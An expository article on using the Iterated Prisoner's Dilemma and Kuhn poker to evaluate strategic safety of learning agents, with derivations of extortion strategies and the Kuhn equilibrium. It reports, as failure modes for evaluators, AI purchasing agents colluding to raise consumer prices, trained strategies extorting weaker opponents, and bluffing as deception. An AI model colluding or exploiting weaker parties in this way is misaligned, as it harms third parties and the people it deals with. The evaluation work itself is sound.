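# The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Kuhn Poker as Tests of Strategic Safety in Learning Agents

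## The two games and what they are meant to test

The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Kuhn poker are two-player games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the dilemma, two players decide round after round whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. In Kuhn poker, they bet on who holds the higher card. Researchers in AI safety put learning agents into both games to see how the agents treat other players and how well they do against them. A learning agent here is any system whose behaviour comes from training or experience during play, including language models and simple reinforcement learners, which adjust their moves by trial and reward.

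Most safety tests examine one model at a time. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GT-HarmBench*, a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for language models, that such tests miss a whole class of failures, and that earlier tests built on games mostly measured capability, or how well a model plays. An agent can pass every single-agent test and still fail when it interacts with other agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents that each serve their own user faithfully will still come into conflict if the users want incompatible things.

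Strategic safety is the extent to which an agent avoids harm that arises from interaction. Suppose a company lets an agent buy its supplies. A seller might exploit the agent by raising the price at every order while the agent keeps paying. The agent might exploit an inexperienced seller by talking the price down below cost. It might deceive a seller by inventing a rival offer to win a discount. It might also collude with another buyer, settling into an arrangement that suits both and hurts somebody else. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) opens with a case of collusion in which two purchasing agents drift into a price-splitting pattern that benefits both their employers and raises costs for consumers, although nobody programmed them to collude.

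The four failures that matter here are being exploited, exploiting a weaker party, coordinating to others' harm, and deceiving. Hammond and colleagues also describe miscoordination, where agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. They trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Neither the dilemma nor Kuhn poker tests for miscoordination, because the players' interests differ in both games.

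### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other is choosing. With the usual payoffs, the first player's points come first in each cell:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T, the temptation, is the 5 that a lone defector gets; R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3; P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1; and S, the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator, is 0. The order T > R > P > S makes the game a dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each, when they could have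 had 3 each by cooperating.

Researchers who study the repeated game usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 > 5. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of only 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a slightly weaker condition, 2R ≥ T + S.

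A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can provide a reason, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves, but this depends largely on whether the players know when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. Since cooperating in round 99 can't change what happens in round 100, both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

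Suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Continued cooperation earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − w) on average over the whole game. Defecting now earns 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) on average. Cooperation does at least as well when w is 1/2 or more, so even a game that lasts two rounds on average can sustain it. Permanent mutual defection is also stable, because nobody gains by cooperating with a player who will defect regardless. The repeated game therefore has no single correct way to play, and proposed strategies range from tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to extortion.

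The Prisoner's Dilemma began as an experiment in January 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute then working on military strategy, had two colleagues play a version with different payoffs for each player a hundred times for pennies. According to *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993), the players would have earned nothing and 50 cents if both had always defected, and 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. They earned 40 and 65 cents. Dresher and Flood took this as evidence that people do not play as game theory predicts, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory.

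John Nash, the mathematician whose theory they were testing, disagreed. He wrote to them that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one large game with many moves, and that one cannot treat the rounds as separate games "as one can in zero-sum cases". (A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss.) Albert Tucker came up with the story of the two prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. Each prisoner can cooperate with the accomplice by staying silent, or defect by confessing. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

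### Kuhn poker

Also in 1950, Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut poker down until he could solve it completely. Real poker has 2,598,960 possible five-card hands. Kuhn's pack has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Both players pay an ante of one unit into the pot, and each draws one card. They then take turns either to bet one further unit or to pass. Two passes in a row, or two bets in a row, end the hand, and the higher card wins. A player who passes after the other has bet gives up the ante. Card players would say "fold" for that kind of pass and "call" for a bet that answers a bet. Only five courses of play are possible:

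| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | fold | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

There are six ways to deal the cards, so the whole game consists of thirty possible hands.

Suppose the first player is dealt the 2 and the second player is dealt the 1. The first player passes. The second player cannot win a comparison of cards, but bets anyway. This is a bluff, a bet with a weak hand made to get the opponent to fold. The first player, holding the 2, knows that the other card is either the 1 or the 3. Folding always loses one unit, while calling wins two units against the 1 and loses two against the 3. If the first player folds, the second player wins the pot with the lowest card in the deck.

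### Terms for describing play

A strategy is a rule that specifies a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the player can face. "Always defect" is a strategy for the dilemma, and "bet and call only with a 3" is one for Kuhn poker. A mixed strategy leaves some choices to chance. For example, the second player might bet with a 1 one time in three after the first player passes.

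In a game with hidden cards, a situation is an information set, which is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart when it must act. The first player above, holding a 2 and facing a bet, was in an information set with two positions, one where the opponent has the 1 and one where it has the 3. The player's decision has to be the same for both. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player.

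The best response to a given opponent is the strategy that earns the most against it. Against a player who always cooperates, the best response is to defect in every round. Against a timid second player who bets and calls only with a 3, the best response includes always betting with a 1, because the timid player will fold a 2. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, explains that training against one fixed opponent pushes an agent towards the best response to that opponent. A developer who trains an agent only against unconditional cooperators should therefore expect an exploiter.

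In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1951) based the theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* on this idea, assuming that players act independently and without communicating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round of the dilemma. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium requires players to randomize, because an opponent who knew that a player always bluffed, or never did, could adjust and profit.

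A two-player zero-sum game also has a value, which is what a player earns on average when both sides play an equilibrium. Kuhn found that the value of his game is −1/18 of a unit per hand for the first player, and so +1/18 for the second. He thought it plausible that the first player's disadvantage came from having to act first. A player's security level is the most that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In Kuhn poker it equals the game value, so a second player who follows the equilibrium strategy will average at least 1/18 of a unit per hand against anyone. The timid second player lacks this guarantee and loses 1/6 of a unit per hand to a best-responding opponent. In the dilemma, a player can guarantee at most 1 point a round, by always defecting, and getting 3 every round requires a partner who cooperates.

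### Why evaluators use the pair

These games are attractive partly because an evaluator can work out what good play looks like before testing anything. In Kuhn poker, the first player has 27 strategies that involve no chance and the second has 64. That makes 1,728 pairings, which a computer can check almost instantly. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an evaluator can compute the best response to any simple fixed opponent, although, as shown earlier, no single strategy is the right answer. Few tests of negotiation or trading allow either calculation.

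Both games also take little compute to run, so an evaluator can repeat a test against many opponents. Arumugam and colleagues used matches of eight rounds in the dilemma and six hands in Kuhn poker, and they report that training a language model on such games takes a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

The better argument for using both games is that each has features the other lacks. In the dilemma, the players have a common interest, since both prefer 3 points to 1, and the only thing a player doesn't know is the other's current choice. In Kuhn poker, each player holds a card the other cannot see, and the players have no common interest. Repetition also changes which behaviour makes sense in the dilemma, whereas Nash's remark about zero-sum games applies to a series of poker hands. A poker player can study an opponent's habits from one hand to the next, but the equilibrium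 strategy for a single hand stays safe over a hundred.

The dilemma also comes up often when people describe AI risks as games. Cobben and colleagues had a language model match entries in a large catalogue of AI risks to six simple games, and 490 of the resulting 1,535 scenarios were based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, more than on any other game. This count is a rough guide at best, because it depends on the model's judgement and one risk could match several games. None of the six games involves private information, such as hidden cards, which Kuhn poker adds.

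| Failure | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Being exploited | Yes: the agent keeps cooperating with a defector | Yes: the agent earns less than the game value |
| Exploiting a weaker party | Yes: the agent defects against a player who always cooperates | In part: the gain is measurable, but winning is the object of the game |
| Coordinating to others' harm | In part: agents can coordinate, but the payoffs include no third party | No: whatever one player gains, the other loses |
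| Deceiving | No: there is no private fact to conceal | Yes: the agent can bluff |

An agent that exploits a timid opponent in Kuhn poker, winning 1/6 of a unit per hand by bluffing, is doing what the rules reward, so an evaluator who wants to call that unsafe needs a reason from outside the game. The case is easier to make in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the exploiter could have cooperated and left both players with 3 points.

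Neither game can show whether agents will coordinate in ways that harm others. Two players cannot collude in a two-player zero-sum game because they have nobody to collude against, so Arumugam and colleagues set their penalties for collusion and for costs to outsiders to zero in Kuhn poker. The dilemma does let agents coordinate, but its payoffs count only the two players. In Tucker's story, the prisoners cooperate by keeping silent, and the payoffs leave out the public, which presumably wants bank robbers convicted. Two firms that keep their prices high can face the same payoffs. An agent that cooperates in every round has shown that it can sustain an agreement, but whether the agreement is good depends on how it affects people outside the game.

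## Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma: reciprocity, generosity and extortion

A strategy for the repeated dilemma can depend on every earlier round, but most of the theory deals with much simpler strategies. A memory-one strategy depends only on what both players did in the last round. With C for cooperate, D for defect and the player's own move first, the possible outcomes of that round are CC, CD, DC and DD. In CD, for example, the player cooperated with a defector and received nothing. Four probabilities describe the strategy, one for cooperating after each outcome.

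| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All of these except always-defect cooperate in the first round. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points, and otherwise changes it.

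Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates with a player who has just defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it can do so at most one time in three without rewarding defection. Suppose it cooperates after a defection with probability q. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately, but in the next round earns 3 points only with probability q, an expected loss of 3(1 − q). The player gains nothing overall by defecting if that loss is at least 2, so q can be no higher than 1/3.

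### From probabilities to scores

The rounds of a match between two memory-one players form a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next round depend only on the outcome of the current one. Players X and Y have cooperation probabilities p₁ to p₄ and q₁ to q₄, in the order of the table. After CC, X cooperates with probability p₁ and Y with probability q₁, so the next round is CC with probability p₁q₁, CD with probability p₁(1 − q₁), and so on. A round that is CD for X is DC for Y, so Y then uses q₃. Over a long match, the share of rounds with each outcome normally approaches a fixed value. Multiplying each share by a player's payoff for that outcome and adding the results gives that player's average score.

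Take two tit-for-tat players who each make the opposite of their intended move one time in a hundred. Their probabilities become (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). After a single slip they take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move, until another slip takes them back to cooperation or on to mutual defection. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points. The same calculation for the other two reciprocal strategies gives much better results:

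| Both players use | Average without errors | Average with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.97 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 2.95 |

When one of two win-stay lose-shift players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, describe win-stay lose-shift as the only memory-one strategy that cooperates with cooperators, retaliates against defection and corrects errors. They add that it evolves only where mutual cooperation is profitable enough, and that the conventional payoffs are a borderline case. Against a player who always defects, win-stay lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting. The defector's payoff therefore alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of 3 points per round, the same as it would have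 earned by cooperating.

### When cooperation can last

The earlier argument about a known last round is called backward induction, and it makes mutual defection the only equilibrium outcome in a game of known length, as Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) note in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*. The argument assumes that both players follow the reasoning back to the first round. Against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat for eight rounds, the best response is to cooperate seven times and then defect, which earns 26 points instead of the 24 for cooperating throughout. An evaluator who tells an agent how long the match will last should expect a defection at the end.

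In an open-ended game, where another round follows with probability w, grim trigger can sustain cooperation once w reaches 1/2, the threshold worked out earlier. Tit-for-tat requires w to be at least 2/3. It stops punishing as soon as the other player cooperates again, so that player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Alternating yields an expected total of 5/(1 − w²), compared with 3/(1 − w) for steady cooperation. Cooperation does at least as well when 5 ≤ 3(1 + w), or w ≥ 2/3. At w = 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat can expect 7.5 points from cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and 7.8 from alternating. A test that only counted defections would therefore penalise an agent for playing the highest-scoring of these three strategies.

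Under the folk theorem, if players in an open-ended game are likely enough to meet again, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the 1 point of mutual defection. Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds one defects and the other still cooperates. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. The favoured player averages about 4 points per round and the other about 1.5. If another round is at least 85% likely after each one, neither player gains by breaking the pattern.

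An agent averaging 1.5 points or 1 point might therefore be playing a best response. A benchmark's designer has to choose and state a standard, such as fairness or total points. Evolution doesn't provide one either. Hilbe and colleagues explain that where everybody plays tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators do just as well and can spread by chance, and defectors can then invade.

### Axelrod's tournaments

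Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, had no best strategy to compute, so he held a competition. Around 1980 he invited experts to submit computer programs and played them against one another in a round robin. The first tournament had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random, and matches lasted 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the shortest program, and it achieved the highest average score. After publishing the results, Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries and an unpredictable end to each match, and tit-for-tat won again.

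Tit-for-tat succeeded without beating any opponent. It defects only in response to a defection, so it can at best draw a match. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation when the opponent does, and opponents can easily understand it.

These properties don't make tit-for-tat the best strategy against every set of opponents. According to Hilbe and colleagues, tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anybody had submitted it. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament of 204 strategies from the open-source Axelrod library. Tit-for-tat came 69th, with 2.64 points a round against 2.94 for the winner. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also used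 this library to test language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the settings. They criticise earlier research for usually drawing conclusions from a few opponents, chosen somewhat arbitrarily.

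An anniversary tournament in 2004 is the clearest case of entrants deciding a ranking. A team from the University of Southampton submitted about 60 of the 223 entries. Their programs opened with a prearranged sequence of moves to recognise one another. When two of them met, one then cooperated throughout while the other defected, so a few chosen programs scored 5 points a round against their helpers. The helpers defected against outsiders, which lowered rivals' scores. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its helpers finished near the bottom.

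With such help, a program could get 5 points a round from a quarter of the field and only 2 from everybody else, and still average 2.75, more than tit-for-tat earned in the tournament of 204. But a program gains nothing from being able to recognise partners if there are none in the field. A library strategy named Handshake opens with C and D, cooperates with any opponent that does the same and defects against the rest. It came last in that tournament.

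The Southampton result also shows how collusion can harm third parties. The payoffs of a single match cover only its two players, but in the tournament ranking, other entrants lost places to programs that were working together. An evaluator who ranks agents by average score needs to check whether several of them come from the same developer or are copies of the same model.

### Extortion

For three decades the usual lesson of Axelrod's tournaments was that fair, simple strategies succeed. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a memory-one player can choose its four cooperation probabilities to force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. Researchers had thought this impossible. Press and Dyson call these strategies zero-determinant because the proof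 sets a determinant to zero.

A shorter argument gives the same result. Over a long match, the number of times a player cooperates hardly changes if one starts counting at round two instead of round one. So take the player's probability of cooperating in the next round, and subtract 1 if it cooperated in this one. Averaged over the match, the difference must be zero. Now consider Press and Dyson's example, the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and call the points a player earns above the 1 point of mutual defection its surplus:

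| Outcome | Chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if it just cooperated | Own surplus | Opponent's surplus | Own surplus minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| CD | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the second column is 1/26 of the last. The second column averages zero over a long match, so the last column does too, which means the player's surplus is three times the opponent's. The strategy is therefore extortionate, with an extortion factor of 3.

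If the opponent always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. Let v be the long-run share of rounds that are CC. Then v = (11/13)v + (7/26)(1 − v), which gives v = 7/11. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points, and the victim averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, which is the three-to-one ratio the strategy enforces.

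The victim still does better by cooperating than by resisting. Against a permanent defector the extortioner soon defects permanently too, and both get 1 point. Anything the victim does to raise its own score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. Press and Dyson tried a factor of 5 against an opponent that repeatedly made small changes to improve its own score. In all ten runs they showed, and in many more they tried, the extortioner ended up with its maximum of 3.94 points and the opponent with 1.59. They had numerical evidence but no proof that this always happens. A reinforcement learner that adjusts only to its own reward is in much the same position.

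Raising the extortion factor brings diminishing returns. At a factor of 10, a fully cooperative victim earns 1.31 points and the extortioner 4.13. As the factor grows, the extortioner's score approaches 13/3 and the victim's approaches 1, where the victim would have no reason to cooperate. At a factor of 1, the two scores are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

An opponent that understands it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. In the example above, refusal lowers the victim's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, but the victim gains nothing from it if the extortioner never changes strategy. A longer memory does not help the victim either. Press and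 Dyson prove that, against a memory-one player, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores as some memory-one strategy.

A zero-determinant player can also fix the opponent's score at any level from 1 to 3 points. The strategy (4/5, 2/5, 2/5, 1/5) holds the score at 2 whatever the opponent does. An evaluator who looked only at the tested agent's score would learn nothing from this strategy, because every agent would score 2.

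### Generosity and the replies to Press and Dyson

The title of Press and Dyson's paper claims that these strategies dominate any "evolutionary opponent". Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the wording in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012). They argued that evolution happens to populations, where a successful strategy increasingly meets copies of itself. Two players who each insist on twice the other's surplus both end up with no surplus.

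A generous strategy reverses the terms of extortion. An extortioner measures from mutual defection and takes the larger share of any gain, whereas a generous player measures from mutual cooperation and accepts the larger share of any loss. With the strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), a player falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its opponent does. Playing it against the extortioner with factor 3 gives these averages for the player named on the left:

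| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2.2 |
| Generous player | 1.4 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous player by 2.2 points to 1.4. But against either opponent, generous or extortionate, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. Once the population reaches five, a lone generous player among extortioners has a higher average score than they do, because the extortioners mostly play each other and earn only 1 point when they do.

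Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this in populations where players tend to copy more successful ones. They proved that certain generous strategies are robust, meaning that selection never favours replacing them with any other strategy. To be robust in a population of N, a generous player's shortfall must be no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times the opponent's. That multiple approaches 2 as the population grows, so the strategy in the table slightly exceeds the limit. In simulations with 100 players who could use only zero-determinant strategies, populations that started with extortion moved to generosity. When mutations could produce any memory-one strategy, populations that were not very small spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Stewart and Plotkin also found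 strategies that could displace win-stay lose-shift, a favourite in earlier evolutionary studies.

Tournament results support this. In the field of 204 strategies, an extortionate strategy with factor 2 won 85% of its matches but finished 200th, with 1.82 points a round. A generous zero-determinant strategy won no matches but finished 31st, with 2.72 points a round. Knight and colleagues also found that the highest scorers, whose developers had trained them to maximise points, extorted weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. A high average score is therefore not evidence that an agent treats weaker parties well.

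The case against extortion depends on extortioners meeting each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), conclude that within one population extortion can help cooperation emerge but cannot be the final outcome of evolution. Extortion does significantly better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. A seller's agent that bargains only with buyers is in a similar position, because it doesn't have to face its own strategy.

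Experiments with people have given mixed results. Hilbe and colleagues (2018) describe two in which an extortionate program beat every human opponent but a generous one earned more on average, apparently because people gave up points to punish unfairness. In one of these studies, participants who knew they were playing a computer cooperated equally with both kinds of program. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that the extortionate program earned more than the generous one when people knew that they were playing a computer and the session was long enough. More than half of the extortionate players eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Resistance to extortion thus seems to depend on caring about fairness, and an agent trained only on its own score has no concern for fairness unless training produces it.

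### Reading an agent's four probabilities

An evaluator who knows an agent's four probabilities can calculate its long-run score against any other memory-one player. Some features need no calculation. If p₁ is 1 and the agent opens with cooperation, it never defects first. A positive p₂ means it sometimes cooperates again after it cooperated and its opponent defected. A low p₃ means it tends to keep defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated, as always-defect and win-stay lose-shift do. If p₄ is 0 and p₂ + p₃ is at most 1, no opponent can outscore the agent over a long match, except in the degenerate case where p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0.

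Extortion requires a more exact pattern. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Knight and colleagues give three conditions:

- p₁ = [2(p₂ + p₃) + 1]/3
- p₄ = 0
- p₂ + p₃ < 1

Press and Dyson's example passes: p₂ + p₃ is 10/13, and the formula gives 11/13 for p₁.

Measured frequencies rarely fit the formula exactly. Knight and colleagues had an extortionate strategy with probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) play 20 rounds against an opponent that alternated between cooperating and defecting. The observed frequencies were 2/2, 1/5, 3/8 and 0/4. With those values for p₂ and p₃, the formula requires a p₁ of 0.72, not the observed 1, so a strict test would fail to identify a strategy known to be extortionate. Estimating a probability near 1/2 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 visits to that one outcome, while an eight-round match gives only seven observations for all four probabilities together.

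The choice of opponent also limits what an evaluator can observe. An unconditional cooperator never defects, so a match against one never reaches CD or DD and provides no data on p₂ or p₄. Knight and colleagues name p₃ and p₄ as the missing pair, but this must be a slip, because an extortioner defects against a cooperator and so reaches DC. They fill such gaps with the agent's overall cooperation rate, which is only a guess about how the agent would respond to defection.

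To allow for measurement error, they calculate the best-fitting extortion factor and the distance between the observed probabilities and the nearest ones that satisfy the extortion equations. The factor means little without the distance. Win-stay lose-shift gets a factor of 16, higher than any deliberately extortionate strategy in the tournament, but it fits the equations poorly, with a squared distance of 1.24 compared with close to zero for true extortioners.

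Noise produces some of the missing outcomes, since occasional errors lead the players into situations they would otherwise avoid, but it also distorts the observed probabilities of cooperation. If an agent's intended move flips with probability e, an intended probability p appears as e + (1 − 2e)p. With 5% errors, tit-for-tat looks like (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05), which an evaluator could mistake for slight generosity combined with occasional unprovoked defection. An extortioner's p₄ rises from 0 to 0.05, so its observed strategy no longer meets the exact definition of extortion. An evaluator who introduced the errors knows e and can solve for p, but errors that come from the agent itself are harder to separate from its strategy.

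The four numbers describe an agent completely only if its moves depend on the last round alone. For an agent with a longer memory, they are averages that can change with the opponent. The top strategies in the tournament of 204 strategies looked extortionate in some matches and cooperative in others, so pooling their matches would have hidden their extortion of weaker players.

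## Strategies in Kuhn poker: value bets, bluffs and the equilibrium

Unlike the repeated dilemma, Kuhn poker has a complete solution, and deriving it takes little more than arithmetic. Most papers since Kuhn's call the cards Jack, Queen and King instead of 1, 2 and 3.

### From 64 plans to five decisions

The table lists the game's twelve information sets. Letters mark the decisions that remain open once the plainly bad moves are gone.

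| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, at the start | bet with probability a | pass | bet with probability k |
| First player, facing a bet after passing | fold | call with probability c | call |
| Second player, after a pass | bet with probability b | pass | bet |
| Second player, after a bet | fold | call with probability d | call |

Each player has six information sets with two moves at each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, or plans with no random choices. Kuhn counted only 27 for the first player because he merged plans that differ only in situations that never arise. For example, a first player who opens with a bet never has to respond to a bet from the opponent.

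Most of these plans contain an obvious mistake. Folding a King to a bet gives up a certain win, and calling with a Jack loses 2 units instead of 1. The second player should also bet a King after a pass, since the bet cannot lose and earns an extra unit if the opponent calls. This is a value bet, a bet made with a strong hand in the hope that an opponent with a worse hand will call.

Betting with a Queen gains nothing, because an opponent with a Jack will fold and one with a King will call. The second player should therefore pass with a Queen after a pass. The first player should also start by passing with a Queen, because calling a later bet loses no more to a King than betting would, and passing gives an opponent with a Jack the chance to bluff. Seven of the twelve decisions now have a fixed answer, which leaves three open for the first player and two for the second.

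### Deriving the equilibrium

The best choice in the open decisions depends on the opponent. If the second player never bluffs, the first player should fold every Queen to a bet. If the first player folds every Queen, the second player should bluff with every Jack. The first player should then call with every Queen, which makes bluffing a mistake again, and this cycle stops only at an equilibrium.

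A player who randomizes between two moves in equilibrium must earn the same average payoff from both, or they would always choose the better one. The opponent's frequencies must therefore make the two payoffs equal.

Suppose the first player has passed with a Queen and faces a bet. If the second player has a Jack, calling wins 2 units, whereas folding loses 1, so calling is better by 3 units. If the second player has a King, calling loses 1 unit more than folding. The second player bets every King and a share b of its Jacks, and the two cards are equally likely, so calling and folding have the same expected value when 3b = 1. The second player must therefore bluff with a Jack one time in three.

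Now suppose the first player has a Jack. Passing loses 1 unit whatever the second player holds. Compared with passing, a bluff gains 2 units if the second player folds and loses 1 more unit if the second player calls. The second player is equally likely to hold a King, which always calls, or a Queen, which calls with probability d. Bluffing and passing therefore have the same expected payoff when 2(1 − d) = d + 1, so the second player must call with a Queen one time in three (d = 1/3).

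Similar reasoning gives the first player's frequencies:

- When the second player faces an opening bet with a Queen, calling gains 3 units against a Jack and costs 1 against a King. The two moves tie if the first player bets Kings three times as often as Jacks, so k = 3a.
- When the second player has a Jack after a pass, a bluff gains 2 units if a Queen folds and costs 1 if a Queen or a King calls. The first player passes with every Queen but only with a share 1 − k of its Kings, so the tie comes when 2(1 − c) = c + (1 − k). This gives c = (1 + k)/3, or a + 1/3.

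These are two equations with three unknowns, so the first player can choose any value of a from 0 to 1/3. At a = 1/3 it bets every King, so k can go no higher. Betting and passing with a King earn the same on average. Betting earns an extra unit when the second player calls with a Queen, and passing earns one when the second player bluffs with a Jack. The second player does each a third of the time when it holds that card. Kuhn described this family of equilibria by how often the first player bets a King, while recent papers such as *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) use how often it bluffs with a Jack.

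### The value of the game

The next table gives the first player's average result for each of the six equally likely deals. The last column uses the equilibrium with a = 1/3, in which the first player always bets with a King and calls with a Queen two-thirds of the time.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Average result for the first player | With a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 + a(2 − 3d) | −2/3 |
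| Jack | King | −1 − a | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | 1 + b(3c − 2) | 1 |
| Queen | King | −1 − c | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | 1 + b(1 − k) | 1 |
| King | Queen | 1 + kd | 4/3 |

When the first player holds a Jack and the second holds a Queen, the first player bluffs one time in three. The second player folds to two-thirds of these bluffs, and the first player wins 1. The second player calls the other third, and the first player loses 2, so the bluffs average zero. The other two times in three, the first player passes and loses 1. The first player's average result for this deal is therefore −2/3.

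The last column adds up to −1/3, and dividing by the six deals gives −1/18. Adding the formulas in the same way gives the first player's average for any choice of the five probabilities:

[a(1 − 3d) + b(3c − 1 − k) + kd − c] / 6

If b and d are both 1/3, the terms in a, c and k cancel, leaving −1/18. The second player then averages at least 1/18 of a unit per hand, whatever the first player does in its three open decisions. If k = 3a and c = a + 1/3, the terms in b and d cancel instead, and the first player averages −1/18 whatever the second player does in its two open decisions.

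### Bluffing too little and too much

Suppose a player follows the equilibrium in everything except its bluffs, with the first player otherwise using the version with a = 1/3. A best-responding opponent produces these averages:

| Player | How often it bluffs with a Jack | Opponent's best response | Player's average | Cost compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Never | Folds every Queen, bets every King | −1/18 | 1/9 |
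| Second | Always | Calls with every Queen, passes with every King at the start | −1/6 | 2/9 |
| First | Never | Folds every Queen | −1/9 | 1/18 |
| First | Always | Calls with every Queen | −5/18 | 2/9 |

A second player who never bluffs loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand instead of winning 1/18. Every ten percentage points that the second player's bluffing rate is above or below one in three reduces that player's average result by 1/30 of a unit per hand. The first player's result also falls by 1/30 for every ten points of bluffing too often, but by only 1/60 for every ten points of bluffing too rarely.

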